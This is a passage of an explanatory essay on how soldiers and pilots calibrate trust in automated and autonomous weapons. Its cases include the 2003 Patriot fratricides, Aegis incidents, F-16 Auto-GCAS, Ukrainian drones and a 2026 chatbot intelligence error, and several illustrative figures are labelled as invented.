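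When the aviators could choose, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching tasks it was already handling. Explanations increased mental workload without significantly raising trust. An army could give operators a similar choice in training by letting them hand over one function at a time. This is harder with a gun that has to shoot down a missile before there is time to ask an operator.

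### What training does to calibration

Training gives soldiers repeated experience with the weapon and a chance to learn when it was wrong, both of which they need to calibrate their trust. Razin and Alexander advise trainers to explain a weapon's limits from the start, begin with small or low-risk tasks, and use simulation to let operators extend their trust gradually. This advice is sensible and fits the chatbot experiments in which people relied less on a bad adviser once they saw its errors, but armies have not published trials of it with autonomous weapons.

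Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports on a study that compared West Point cadets with young civilians. The study did not test a training course, so it does not directly support the title's claim about training. The cadets also knew more about AI and were more likely to check its reported confidence. Michael Horowitz, one of the study's authors, told Defense One that it suggests such training could work, but that the cadets' preparation is probably not typical of the military.

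A proper test would assign some platoons at random to a new course and others to the usual one, then see when each relies on the weapon. Suppose trainers show an operator 40 simulated attacks, in half of which the drone has picked the wrong vehicle. These invented results show why a single trust score would not be enough:

| | Right attacks she allows (of 20) | Wrong attacks she allows (of 20) | Overall reliance | Correct decisions |
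|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 14 | 80% | 60% |
| After a good course | 17 | 4 | 53% | 83% |
| After a course that only frightens her | 10 | 6 | 40% | 60% |

Both courses reduce her reliance on the drone and would probably lower her score on a questionnaire, but only the good course teaches her to tell the drone's mistakes from its successes. The trainers would also have to tell her how rarely the drone errs in normal use, or she might leave the course expecting it to be wrong half the time. They would need to test her again months later, because the skill could fade before she deploys.

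Training can also make calibration worse. According to Razin and Alexander, the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had time to question the system's output but had been trained to trust it.

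## Why did Patriot crews trust their system too much?

Patriot crews trusted their system too much in 2003 mainly because the US Army had taught them to. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misidentified what it was tracking, but the Army had not covered this in the crews' training. Over-trust only partly explains the shootdowns, because equipment, communications and orders also failed.

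### How Patriot identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", which the software classifies by its speed, location, flight path and electronic emissions. The system also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with a code. A correct code identifies the aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, or it may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or missing codes.

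In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends targets and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, tells the history of this automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything that Safeguard's radar picked up in a nuclear war would have been hostile, and one missed warhead could have destroyed a city, so it made sense to fire readily. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a mistaken shot is more likely and does more harm.

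Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators also had few points at which they could influence what it did. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

### What the Army learned from 1991

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of the defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraq's Scud missiles. The Army was proud of the results, but scientists soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

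In one undisputed failure, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers because a timing error had built up in a Patriot computer that had been running for too long. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) notes that specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

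Hawley also heard of several close calls in which Patriot nearly engaged friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Nobody died in them, and in his view the Army's pride turned into complacency and then into unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. Even if the Scud interceptions showed that Patriot could hit a ballistic missile, they were poor evidence that it could tell a missile from a friendly jet, a separate ability that needed its own evidence before crews trusted it.

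After the war, the Army assigned less experienced soldiers to its Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley thinks this was backwards. An operator who only supervises a machine has less to do from minute to minute, but needs to understand the machine better to know when to step in.

### Warnings and test results

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about these problems, and he urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious. He says he had no success. More than a decade later, he gave the paper to an officer investigating the 2003 shootdowns, and one of the investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

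Hawley has a stake in this story because it proves him right. The 1992 paper was also unpublished, and the version published in 2005 as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot be the original text. But Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) covered the subject well before the invasion, and the Army's own tests pointed to the same conclusion.

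Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), which reports on his laboratory's investigation of the shootdowns, describes those operational tests. The series had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem when they upgraded the software, and information about it did not reach training, tactics or procedures. Ding adds that testers had identified the specific risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

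The tests could not have shown how often such mistakes would happen in a real war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft over 30 days in a region with about 60 Patriot batteries. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,500. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. At 20 flights a day, that would take more than eight years. But the Army didn't need to know the rate to warn its crews that the mistake was possible.

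The same figures show why crews should have been wary of treating an unanswered IFF query as a sign of an enemy. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during those 30 days. If only 1 friendly flight in 100 had failed to answer, there would have been about 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so only about 2% of the silent objects would have been hostile. The true failure rate is not public, but the Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly" and that this was no surprise after many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem.

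### What the crews learned

Hawley wrote in a 2007 report that Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised set routines until they could perform them without error, and their commanders took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

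The Defense Science Board thought that this deference to the software would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. A crew that stopped to question each track during such an attack could let several missiles through. Hawley agrees that a heavy attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. The Army had prepared its crews to trust the system under those conditions, but they did not occur in Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

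The work also made it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the work of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The events ran as follows:

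1. Before take-off, ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF and found it working. It later failed, probably because it lost power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and had no way of knowing.
2. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the jet was returning from Iraq and began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait.
3. Its flight path now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq was known to have.
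4. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
5. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. Their Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft were using.
6. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

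The crew could have checked very little in that minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF.

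The crew could also have waited, and the board found that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have seemed risky. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, the crew's training and the routes set for returning aircraft. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to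 Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

Accounts also differ on whether Patriot fired by itself. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that the battery that fired was in a semi-autonomous mode and that a human accepted the wrong identification. The British account fits Scharre's version better because it describes a crew deciding whether to engage and then launching. If Scharre's version is correct, a human in the loop approved a shot they could have vetoed.

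### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. At battalion headquarters, the officer directing the defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare them. He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own radar seeker, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

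The standby rule was meant to add a human decision, but it gave the word "ready" a second meaning that the officer apparently didn't have in mind. An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight. He does not say how long the crews had, but notes that there is often too little time to ask a higher authority for permission to engage a ballistic missile.

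Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not specify which. Hawley insists that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts may be right if the training had drifted from the written procedures.

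Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a third version, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses. According to that report, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is hard to reconcile with an accidental launch, unless the analysts counted the "ready" order as approval. If the operator knowingly approved a launch, he trusted the track too much, but if he only meant to prepare for one, the main failure was that he didn't know what his system would do.

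Ding describes how Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, which may be what happened here. The crews may have been reassured that several posts agreed, but if the batteries' radars were creating the error together, this agreement was weak evidence that the missile was real.

Pilots trusted Patriot much less than its crews did. Its radars often locked on to friendly aircraft, and on 25 March an American F-16 pilot responded to a lock by firing a missile at a Patriot battery. Nobody was killed. UPI (2003) reports that White named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. He judged the system more accurately than the Army did, but he had no control over whether it fired.

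### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy uses similar automation differently. Its Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can also fire without human approval. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in their 2024 study of automation bias.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Aegis crews can also turn on automated functions separately. For example, they might let the computer send IFF queries within one area but make the identity and firing decisions themselves. Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators few such choices.

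The Navy and Army also trained their crews differently. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to examine a silent contact. It describes training as never-ending. Hawley says that Army training before 2003 concentrated on certifying crews for the duty rota, and that instructors judged them largely on drills. Even in 2017, he thought that Patriot operators changed jobs before they became truly proficient.

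The contrast has limits, because the same Navy manual requires the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF answer arrives. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado did much the same.

Aegis crews have also made terrible mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

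Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation, in which people disbelieved a machine that was right. Ding's account makes that doubtful, because the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had fought in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited space on the screen, and said that the Navy had never asked for one.

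Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. In one reconstruction, the computer gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew then asked about 4474, they would have trusted the computer's answer, which was accurate but described the Navy aircraft.

The Navy's later training manual also cannot show how the Vincennes crew had learned to treat Aegis in 1988. More recently, in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile, and that the officer in charge of the watch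 did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks. The Navy's methods look better suited to catching a machine's errors, but nobody has shown that they lead to fewer wrongful attacks. Kahn and colleagues do not compare how often the two systems misidentify aircraft under similar conditions.

### How much did over-trust explain?

One way to weigh the causes is to ask what would probably have happened if each had been absent.

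| If this had been different | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's IFF had worked | The British board says that a Mode 4 answer would have prevented the shootdown. | It might not have helped if the track was false, as Hawley says. |
| The battery had been in full contact with headquarters | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. | Headquarters gave the "ready" order, so contact alone was not enough. |
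| The software had classified tracks better | Narrower criteria might have excluded the Tornado. | Without the false track, nobody would have had a reason to ready the launchers. |
| The crew had doubted the system and waited | The software would probably have reclassified the jet. | Somebody might have kept the launchers on standby or aborted the missile. |

Over-trust contributed to both shootdowns but was not enough to cause either by itself. It probably mattered more in the Tornado case, because the crew had a minute to decide and a human apparently chose to fire. In the F/A-18 case, confusion about the controls may have mattered more than over-trust.

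Ding mostly blames how the Army and its contractors developed the software. They left most testing with users until late, when fundamental changes were too expensive. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's identification problems left them too little time and information. His view seems too pessimistic in the Tornado case, given the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But he is right that the crew could not have known which of the system's outputs to doubt if nobody had told them about its faults.

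Hawley's investigation reached a similar conclusion. The Army called it the Patriot Vigilance project because Vane worried that operators had not been vigilant enough. Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and warned against blaming the crews too much. The crews trusted Patriot more than it deserved, but their trust was fairly reasonable based on the evidence the Army had given them.

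The Army later changed its rules so that crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode. According to Brookings, the Army's manual still allows automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and says crews typically use that mode against them. Patriot had misidentified the two jets it wrongly targeted in 2003, one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the new rule alone would not have protected either.

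## How does trust change in combat, after failures and after updates?

Soldiers keep revising their trust in a weapon in combat. They trust it more when they see it work at a moment that matters, and less when it fails for no reason they can find. Even without any new experience, their trust can no longer match the weapon's reliability if engineers change the software or the enemy learns to fool it. In 2003, Patriot crews had little chance to correct their trust before it led to deaths. American F-16 pilots have had much longer to get used to a system that takes control of the aircraft from them, and researchers began asking them about it soon after it entered service.

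### A system that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, detects an imminent crash, levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

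Earlier systems only gave a warning. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that this wasn't enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms and couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious. Even so, pilots fiercely resisted a computer that would fly the aircraft for them, according to ASASI's slides *Distrust of Automation* (2021), which date the system's development back to at least 1983.

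The designers of Auto-GCAS gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding the ground because pilots can switch the system off. A hypothetical version that prevents 98% of crashes when on, and that pilots leave on for 95% of their flying, would prevent about 93% of crashes overall. A more cautious version might prevent 99.5% when on, but if its needless pull-ups led pilots to leave it on only 70% of the time, it would prevent about 70% overall.

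To learn what pilots would tolerate, testers had them fly towards the ground in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The testers measured each limit in time before impact, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground. The "nuisance budget" is the time between a pilot's limit and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The software can act during this time without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground.

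Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its pull-up resembled the one they had learned to fly. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the danger grows, which helped the pilots anticipate when the system would take over.

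### What changed in the squadrons

Test pilots know a system unusually well, so their trust may not be typical. The Air Force installed Auto-GCAS across its F-16 fleet in September 2014, and its researchers then planned a four-year study of ordinary pilots at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Lachance (2015) reports in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that by February 2015 the system had been credited with its first save, an F-16 over Syria. In *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Hickey analysed what led pilots to accept the system, using a survey of 142 F-16 pilots taken shortly after its introduction.

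*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. The pilots generally welcomed Auto-GCAS and trusted it partly because it had saved lives, but they kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. When the system went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. This can be sensible, since a broken sensor on one aircraft is no reason to distrust the others, but if the software were at fault, the same habit would keep pilots from blaming it.

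The researchers concluded from interviews, not from records of how the pilots flew, that pilots trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. They had not expected pilots to say that an activation did not harm their reputation. If it had, pilots might have switched the system off to avoid embarrassment.

The interviews also revealed a risk that the arrowheads would change how pilots fly, by showing them how close the aircraft is to the point where the computer will intervene. Lyons and colleagues had warned that a pilot who believed the system would always save him might fly more recklessly and use it as a combat tool. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

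The system continued to save pilots. In one case, a pilot flying with an instructor blacked out in a turn without the narrowing of vision that usually warned him. He woke to hear the word "recover". AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that by then the system had rolled the jet upright and raised its nose, with a few thousand feet to spare. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, count four confirmed saves, and the laboratory later counted 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Pilots talk about the system because of these saves, but the counts don't give its success rate because they leave out crashes it failed to prevent.

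### Why a rescue is different from an attack

Pilots could learn to trust Auto-GCAS partly because its successes are hard to dispute. A pilot who wakes up in a climbing aircraft knows that it would otherwise have crashed. But a drone crew that sees a vehicle explode may never learn whether it was the right vehicle, so a long run of apparent successes can increase the crew's trust even if some of them were errors that ought to reduce it.

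The harm from a mistake also differs. If a needless pull-up is a thousandth as bad as a fatal crash, then under the decision rule for attacks, the system would pull up whenever the probability of a crash was above about 0.1%. If a weapon's wrongful attacks are nine times as bad as its missed ones, it should attack only when the probability that the attack is right is at least 90%. Auto-GCAS waits much longer than the 0.1% threshold implies, but only because pilots would otherwise switch it off.

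The F-16 studies are a better guide to trust in a gun that protects its own ship from missiles than to trust in a drone that looks for vehicles near a village. The F-16 system keeps pilots from hitting the ground, which doesn't change to deceive the software the way an enemy does after learning how it works. The pilot also benefits personally from the system he is trusting, while the people most at risk from a drone's mistake may be civilians who have no say in its use.

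### When jamming leaves no choice

Drone crews in Ukraine often can't wait until they trust the software, because jamming may cut their radio link during an attack. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said its forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in strikes, according to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. The software can recognise equipment and people and lock on to them, so a drone can finish its attack after losing contact with the operator.

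The ministry's figure shows that Ukraine uses this software widely, but not how often the drones hit the right target, when crews switch the autonomy on, or whether they trust it. The figure also comes from a government at war, which has reasons to advertise its technology.

How much a crew has to trust a drone depends on who picks the target. Some drones can continue an attack after losing the operator's signal, as those that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could. If the operator has already selected a tank on the screen, the operator has to trust the software to keep following it. If the drone chooses among several vehicles after losing the signal, the operator also has to trust it to identify them. A crew could reasonably accept the first arrangement but refuse the second.

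Heavy use of a system can also hide operators' distrust of it. An operator flying a drone himself might expect to hit the target 60% of the time with a good signal, 5% if jamming cuts the signal, and 40% if the software takes over. He will probably let the software take over when he loses the signal, although he would much rather fly the drone himself.

Jamming removes his alternatives, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising civilians. Over 100 jammed attacks, the software would hit 35 more targets than he could by hand. If it also hit ten harmless vehicles, and each of those mistakes was nine times as bad as a missed target, the harm would equal 90 missed targets, against a gain of 35. In that case, he should let the drone crash in an empty field. With two wrongful hits, the harm would fall to 18 and using the software would be worthwhile by this measure, though the law might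 still forbid it.

Hit rates, whether they come from a manufacturer or a brigade, need similar care. These invented results for 100 launches would support several different claims:

| Result | Drones |
|---|---|
| Launched | 100 |
| Reached the area and locked on to something | 50 |
| Hit what they had locked on to | 40 |
| Hit an enemy vehicle | 34 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate, since 40 of the 50 drones that locked on to a target hit something. A brigade planning how many drones to buy would care more that only 34 of 100 launches destroyed an enemy vehicle. A commander worried about civilians would need to know that 6 of the 40 hits, or 15%, were on the wrong object. All three figures depend on when crews use the software. It will look better if crews save it for tanks in open fields than if they use it in a town, and it may look worse than it is if they switch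 it on only when jamming is severe.

An independent investigator would therefore have to count the drones that never arrived and examine what the others hit. Crews can rarely do this themselves during the fighting.

### How far distrust spreads

After one failure, a crew has to decide what else to distrust. One unreliable machine can reduce trust in the reliable machines around it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. This resembles the contagion between parts of a system that Razin and Alexander warn about. However, laboratory studies mostly used simple tasks and participants who were not real operators.

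*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons, who had also studied Auto-GCAS, tested the effect with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios while supervising four drones. The pilots had to watch for errors, report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

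The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase their mental workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no clear difference. Lyons stressed that this was one small study that others need to repeat. With 13 pilots, it could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

Pilots who trusted the drones more also reported a lower workload. Trust might have made their work easier, or they might have become more trusting because they found the work easy. A pilot who has stopped checking the drones would report a low workload too.

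Distrust should also sometimes extend beyond the machine that failed. The Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly alongside piloted fighters. War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, by a test pilot of these aircraft, explains that all versions share core autonomy software. If one attacks the wrong truck because its camera is dirty, the pilot can keep trusting the others, but if the shared software made the mistake, the others may be about to make it too.

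When an autonomous weapon fails, the pilot often can't tell whether the others share the fault. If the others would misidentify 2% of vehicles without the fault and 30% with it, and the two possibilities are equally likely, the pilot should expect an error rate of 16% until somebody finds the cause. It is then reasonable to distrust the whole group, even if most of the weapons in it turn out to work properly.

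### Winning trust back

Trust changes throughout a machine's use. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, 2025) treats it this way in a case study of trust between people and an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Weapon crews usually find it hardest to know how quickly trust should return after a failure.

A single failure can rightly outweigh many successes. Suppose a sound drone fails on 2% of missions and a faulty one on 20%, and a crew is 90% sure its drone is sound. A failure is ten times as likely if the drone is faulty, so one failure cuts the odds that it is sound from 9:1 to 0.9:1, or about 47%. Each successful mission then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, so the crew needs 12 successes in a row to regain its original confidence. A commander who complains that soldiers gave up on a good weapon after one mistake may be asking them to ignore evidence.

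The crew can recover its confidence faster if somebody finds the cause. A useful explanation lets soldiers predict when the failure will happen again. If they know that the camera fogs when the drone climbs quickly out of warm air, they can avoid the problem or check for it. Hearing that "the system encountered an anomaly" may reassure them, but it doesn't help them do either.

How much a crew should trust a promise to fix a fault depends on the work behind it. If engineers can reproduce the failure on a range, change the software and show that the failure no longer occurs, the crew has a reason to trust the drone again before it has flown another 12 missions. If they only announce that the next version will be better, the crew learns nothing about the version it is using.

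An *apology* is weaker still when it comes from a machine. A person who admits a mistake also accepts consequences and can decide to act differently. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army's Rangers describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm where the enemy was, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

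His men could use that admission when deciding whether to follow him again. A drone that displayed "I'm sorry" would not help them decide whether to rely on it again, because the words would not change what it did on the next mission. The message might even make a crew feel better about a drone that still had the fault. An apology from an engineer who knew about the fault can mean more, particularly if he also lists the other faults he knows about.

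The Auto-GCAS programme relied on more than the crashes it prevented to win pilots over. According to ASASI's slides, it also surveyed and interviewed pilots extensively, made the system's behaviour visible to them, and revised the design repeatedly. Unlike an attempt to repair trust through better publicity, this process meant that pilots' complaints could change the system itself.

### When earned trust goes out of date

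Soldiers' experience with a weapon is evidence of how one version of it performs in one kind of place, against an enemy with a certain level of knowledge about it. If any of these changes, some of that experience no longer applies. Soldiers may not notice this, because the weapon looks the same and they remember it working well.

Suppose an update is meant to improve a drone's battery life, and the engineers are 90% sure that it didn't affect target recognition. If they are right, the drone still misidentifies 1% of vehicles. If the update made recognition worse, the rate is 10%. The crew should now expect an error rate of 1.9%, nearly double the old one, even though the update probably did no harm. Two hundred good missions with the previous version are not evidence of whether the update affected recognition.

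Formal retesting should catch many such faults, but a unit can also run its own check. For the first few days after an update, the drone could identify each target without being allowed to attack, while soldiers compare its identifications with the camera image. Twenty correct identifications in a row would raise the probability that the update was harmless from 90% to about 98%. This works only if the vehicles resemble those the drone will encounter in battle and the soldiers can identify them correctly.

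When a crew moves to a new theatre, only some of its experience with a weapon still applies. A crew that goes from desert to farmland can keep most of its trust in the drone's motors and controls, but it should start over in judging how well the drone tells tanks from tractors. Knowledge about Auto-GCAS also transferred only partly between aircraft. Lyons and colleagues found that the time limit pilots would accept was the same for all aircraft, but the pull-up had to suit each aircraft's aerodynamics. When the Air Force moved the system to the F-35 in 2019, it could therefore reuse the time limit more safely than the pull-up.

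Enemy deception is harder to detect because nobody announces it. A unit can look for changes in a drone's behaviour by tallying how often it breaks off a dive. If a drone normally breaks off 1 dive in 20, the chance that it will break off at least 5 of its next 20 is about 1 in 400. A crew that sees this should stop and investigate, since the enemy may have found a way to confuse the camera. A good decoy produces no such warning, because the drone locks on with high confidence, dives and signals a hit. Somebody has to inspect the wreckage or watch through another drone to discover the deception. These checks are especially important when the hit rate seems unusually good.

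The test pilot in War on the Rocks found that the hardest part of working with an autonomous aircraft was behaviour that was "both correct and unexpected". Crews treat a surprise from an ordinary aircraft as a malfunction, but an autonomous wingman might leave its position to distract an enemy fighter and save the pilot's life. The same manoeuvre might also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft.

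The test pilot compares the new role to a dog handler's and wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such machines. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the machine, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person, and express the risk as a probability. It would also account for how much attention the operator can spare. The test pilot argues that operators will have no reason to trust the aircraft without guidance on when to intervene and who is responsible as conditions change.

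This is a sensible proposal, but a probability in a manual can go out of date too. The risk of a collision might be 1 in 10,000 with one version of the software and 1 in 1,000 with the next. The manual also has to distinguish unexpected movements from unexpected choices of target, because a pilot can often tolerate an odd route, but an odd target should normally be a reason to stop the attack.

### Seconds to decide

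Operators under attack have little time for this reasoning, so they act mostly on trust they formed earlier. In September 2026 Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, told an Air Force conference that trust is crucial when a threat leaves an airman only seconds. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt also said an officer facing a mass of drones may hesitate to fire because he could run out of interceptors, and will fire more readily if he trusts a cheaper weapon to do the job.

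Hiatt wants people to start in the loop and eventually move outside it. He works for a company that sells counter-drone weapons, so his claim that they deserve trust needs support from independent tests. His point about time is easier to accept. If 12 drones arrive over 30 seconds, an operator who approves each shot has an average of two and a half seconds per drone. That is enough time to stop an obvious mistake but not to examine the evidence, so the unit has to decide before the attack whether the weapon is good enough and where friendly aircraft will be.

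Handing control back to a person at the last moment may not help. In Stanford research that Gupta describes, drivers who took over from automated cars needed time to readapt before they could steer safely. If a drone hands control to its operator two seconds before impact, the decision could therefore be worse than either would have made alone. In the research on faulty AI advice that Gupta cites, people also reported more confidence in their answers even after the AI had misled them. If operators react the same way, their confidence will be of little use to a commander judging whether they were right.

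### A ship's cargo and a school in Iran

Decision-support tools provide only partial evidence about trust in combat, because they don't use force themselves and people have more opportunities to stop their errors. But two cases from the 2026 war with Iran show how trust in information can spread through a military organisation.

In the first, a US special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Thorne, relying on a CNN investigation, reports that the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". A boarding party was getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

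The second use of AI made the error look more official without checking it. Readers of the report might have thought they were trusting an analyst's judgement when they were mostly trusting a chatbot's output. Thorne recommends labelling AI output clearly, which would at least tell readers where it came from, and testing it against independent sources before anyone acts on it. CNN's sources also said that such errors were not uncommon and that pressure to produce intelligence faster was making them more likely, but they gave no error rate. A person did stop this error, though very late.

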